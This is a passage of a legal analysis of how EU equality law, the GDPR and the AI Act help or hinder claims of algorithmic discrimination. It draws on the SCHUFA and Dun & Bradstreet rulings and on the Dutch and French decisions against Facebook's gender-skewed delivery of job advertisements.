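An organisation with good records can rebut the presumption. One European case that Lütz lists concerned Proctorio, exam software that checks students' faces by webcam. A Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam complained that it had trouble detecting her face. In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found enough evidence for a presumption of discrimination. In October 2023, based on the university's log data, it accepted that the software had not disadvantaged her because of her skin colour.

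### Where a claim against a model gets stuck

Suppose a woman from the minority in the warehouse example applies from district X and gets a standard rejection. Even when the Act requires the chain to tell her that software helped rank her, the chain will not have to reveal how other applicants scored.

To claim indirect discrimination, she must identify a rule and show its effect on her group. The rule may be a weight on her district, or small weights on dozens of variables that together indicate her district. To show the effect, she needs figures on other applicants. Suppose her union finds 20 minority applicants and 20 others, and learns that the chain invited 6 of the minority applicants and 10 of the others to interview. The gap is 20 percentage points, but with so few people its margin of error is about 30 points, so the chain could plausibly attribute the gap to chance. With 200 people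 in each group and the same interview rates, the margin would be about 9 points, but only the chain has a list of its applicants.

Deman identifies two obstacles besides the opacity of the model. The source code, input data and technical records that could prove the case are usually confidential. Even a claimant who obtained them would have to pay for statistical expertise as well as a lawyer, which may exclude people with little money.

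A Finnish case shows how much easier a claim is when the scoring method is known. A man with no record of payment problems applied for credit to buy building materials, and the lender refused him based on a score that gave points for sex, age, first language and place of residence. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, and prohibited the practice.

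Claimants can sometimes produce their own evidence by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one detail, a method known as situation testing. Lütz raises it as a possible solution when evidence is scarce. A union could send the chain 100 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's district. But the union would first have to suspect that the district affects the outcome, and national courts differ on whether they accept such tests.

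### Credit scores and explanations

Data protection law offers another way to get evidence. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

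In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, decided in December 2023), a bank refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would owe an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

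The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells employers ready-made scores of job applicants. If a supplier only runs software on an employer's behalf, the employer would normally have to give the explanation. If a recruiter reads every CV and gives the score little weight, Article 22 probably does not apply.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, decided in February 2025) established what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated check had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula is not enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the outcome may help. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give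 it to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

For the applicant from district X, such an explanation might be that her score was 44 and would have been 61 with an address elsewhere. This identifies the rule but not its effect on her group. She could then use published population figures to show that members of the minority are much more likely to live in X. The explanation and the figures together could be enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. The method works less well if the model uses hundreds of weak proxies, because changing any one of them would have little effect on the score.

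Article 86 of the Act adds a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations". It will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

| | GDPR | Article 86 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any that process personal data | High-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
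| Human involvement | Little or none in the decision | A person may make the decision on the basis of the output |
| Who explains | Whoever controls the data processing | The deployer |
| Content | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Role of the system and main elements of the decision |

The main beneficiaries are people about whom a human makes the final decision, as in most recruitment. Deman argues that the duty to explain should fall on the provider, which chose the model, rather than the deployer, which may not understand it. The Act's justification is that deployers know best how they use the system. A warehouse chain could explain that its recruiters saw only the top 50 applicants, but would need the provider's help to explain why someone ranked 300th.

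Deman also notes that Article 86 does not specify how detailed an explanation must be, and that even a developer may be unable to explain a complex neural network. Software that generates explanations can produce inconsistent ones for similar people, and a company could manipulate the software. A deployer might therefore give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its score. An applicant would struggle to detect this without access to the model.

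### Complaints, documents and equality bodies

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a union could complain about a recruitment tool based on test results. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. Breaches of most duties for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but a fine does not reverse an applicant's rejection.

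Under Article 77 of the 2024 text, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request any documentation that the Act requires companies to create or keep, if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. An equality body could therefore obtain bias tests that an applicant cannot see, but it must keep the material confidential, so it may not be able to pass it on to the applicant.

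Under the Commission's draft of the 2026 amendment, equality bodies would instead send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, which would obtain the documents from the company if necessary. Lütz, speaking in April 2026 while negotiations continued, described the result as "less powers" for these bodies. Using an intermediary can cause delay, and an equality body might have to reveal its suspicions to an authority with other priorities. But the market surveillance authority may have more technical staff and more leverage over a large company.

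Two 2024 directives give equality bodies powers that do not depend on the Act. Directive (EU) 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination at work, and Directive (EU) 2024/1499 covers most of the other areas in the equality directives. These powers are needed because, according to a recital that Lütz quotes, evidence is "often not in the possession of the victim". Member states had to implement both directives by 19 June 2026. Member states must let equality bodies investigate suspected discrimination, with effective access to the necessary information, and take part in court proceedings. Each state decides whether its body issues binding decisions or non-binding opinions.

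These powers may be more useful than Article 77. They apply to every algorithm within the scope of equality law, including those outside the high-risk list, and equality bodies can use them before December 2027. Their usefulness will depend largely on whether governments give the bodies enough money to hire people who can analyse a model.

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim damages for harm caused by AI. It would have allowed courts to order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and to presume that the company had breached its duty of care if it refused. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

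Deman thinks the withdrawal left one of the Act's central shortcomings unresolved, but notes that the proposal was limited. For example, a company could have avoided the presumption of causation for a high-risk system by showing that the claimant had access to enough evidence and expertise. The disclosure rule would have mattered most to the applicant from district X, because it addressed her lack of evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but according to its recitals, discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

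### Facebook's job advertisements

The most important European rulings so far concern people who never applied for the jobs advertised. Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, first tested Facebook's job advertisements in Britain in 2021. It did not ask Facebook to favour either sex, so Facebook's delivery algorithm determined who saw them. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses.

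Global Witness repeated the test in 2022 and 2023 in six countries, including France and the Netherlands. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, used gender-neutral wording and images, and paid Facebook to show them for about a week, according to an interview with Berty Bannor in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Bannor is a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann. The table uses figures from a Global Witness announcement on the news site Ekklesia. For some jobs it gives only the share of men, and the share of women is the remainder.

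| Advertisement | Where | Women among those who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% |
| Chef | Netherlands | About 21% |
| Psychologist | France | About 88% |
| Pilot | France | About 25% |
| Preschool teacher | All six countries | 78.6% |
| Mechanic | All six countries | About 9% |

The contrast between jobs is stronger evidence than any single figure, because if more women than men had used Facebook that week, women would have been over-represented in every audience. The test does not show why the audiences differed. The algorithm may have relied on users' sex, their past clicks or both. A claimant does not have to explain the difference to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination.

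On 12 June 2023, Global Witness and women's rights organisations complained to the Dutch institute and to the Défenseur des droits, the French equality body. The Dutch institute ruled on 18 February 2025. Its ruling followed the two steps of the burden of proof, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. The institute treated showing job advertisements as a service under Dutch equality law. It found that the test established a presumption of indirect sex discrimination and that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, had not rebutted it. It also held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it.

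Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The company had also told Global Witness that it did not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. This did not address the test result, because Facebook's own algorithm had produced the difference. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that data on gender could be part of the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotypes. The complainants lost on age, although their test had also found differences between age groups.

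The French body reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination, as quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. This classification is surprising because, if gender is an input and the system treats people differently because of it, one could argue that the discrimination is direct. Meta would have had little chance of justifying direct discrimination, but both complaints succeeded without that argument.

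HCAMag reports that the French body gave Meta three months to adopt measures. Meta rejected the decision and said it was considering its options, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither ruling is binding, because the Dutch institute issues opinions and the Défenseur makes recommendations, though the Défenseur can publish a report if an organisation ignores them. The complainants would need a court to force Meta to change its algorithm. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department had already required Facebook to develop a new system for delivering housing advertisements, which suggests that a remedy is technically possible.

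Both decisions rested on equality law. Kgomosotho writes that the Dutch institute applied Directive 2000/78/EC, but that directive does not cover sex discrimination, and the complainants' lawyers cite Dutch equal treatment legislation. The Act lists targeted job advertising as a high-risk use, but its duties did not yet apply, so it played no part in either decision.

The complainants succeeded because they could buy advertisements on Facebook and see who received them. According to Bannor, their results showed only the effects of sex and age. They suspected that ethnic origin might matter too but could not test it. An outsider cannot buy access to an employer's private ranking of applicants, so this method has no direct equivalent for most hiring tools.

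### Does the Act only support discrimination law?

Kgomosotho argues that the Act's technical approach limits it to a "supporting function" within EU non-discrimination law. Deman thinks the Act regulates bias and reaches a similar conclusion, because none of its articles on bias settles whether an outcome is discrimination. Even Article 86 only helps someone understand a decision.

This correctly describes how the laws divide the work, but it is less useful for judging which of them will prevent more harm. Suppose a tool unlawfully rejects 600 people in a year. If one in 50 suspects discrimination and one in four of those can find enough evidence, three people win their cases. A provider that finds and corrects the bias before release protects all 600, including the 588 who would never have suspected anything. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a pilot's job is in the same position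 as those 588, because she has no rejection letter to question.

This case for prevention holds only if providers do the work properly, and most will assess their own systems. If they do this badly and authorities rarely check, the 588 will be no better off, and a CE marking may discourage the other 12 from complaining. Lawsuits also help prevent discrimination, because one lost case can persuade other employers to test their tools.

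In the Dutch Facebook ruling, the institute derived a duty to monitor an algorithm from equality law, without relying on a high-risk list or a technical standard. If courts adopted that view, equality law would overlap with the Act, requiring some of the same checks for more systems. For now it is the view of one national body in a non-binding opinion.

### Breach and compliance as evidence

Failure to meet the AI Act's requirements could also become evidence in a discrimination case. Suppose an equality body discovers that the warehouse supplier never checked its data for ethnic bias, a check Article 10 will require. That omission could help support a presumption of discrimination, especially alongside a gap in invitations between ethnic groups. It would not prove that the tool disadvantaged anyone, since an unchecked model may still treat groups alike.

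German employment law offers a precedent for treating a breach of a legal duty as evidence of discrimination. Public employers must invite severely disabled applicants to interview unless they are obviously unsuitable, and the Federal Labour Court treats a failure to do so as evidence of disability discrimination. The comparison is imperfect because Article 10 protects many groups rather than one. The applicant would also usually be suing an employer over its supplier's breach, whereas in the German cases the employer itself broke the duty.

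Missing records may help a claimant more than a breach of Article 10 alone. In *Danfoss*, the employer had to prove that it had not discriminated, partly because nobody could understand its pay system. A chain that could not produce the logs it must keep would be in a similar position. A court could also reasonably draw a stronger inference from a deployer's refusal to give an explanation under Article 86 than from the refusal in *Meister*. The deployer would be breaking the law, whereas the German company had no duty to give Meister information.

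Compliance should not by itself defeat a claim. The Act leaves equality law intact, and the Court held in *Dekker* that an employer's liability for discrimination does not depend on fault, so a chain cannot use the supplier's CE marking as a defence. But in an indirect discrimination case, the supplier's tests could help the chain rebut the presumption, as the log data helped the university in Amsterdam. The tests would be most persuasive if they covered the chain's own applicants and used labels other than its past hiring decisions.

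The same file could also harm the defence. If the supplier recorded that minority applicants scored lower and that dropping the district would reduce accuracy only slightly, the chain would struggle to argue that it needed to use the district. Some companies may respond by testing only what the law clearly requires, while others may remove the district as a precaution before anyone sues.
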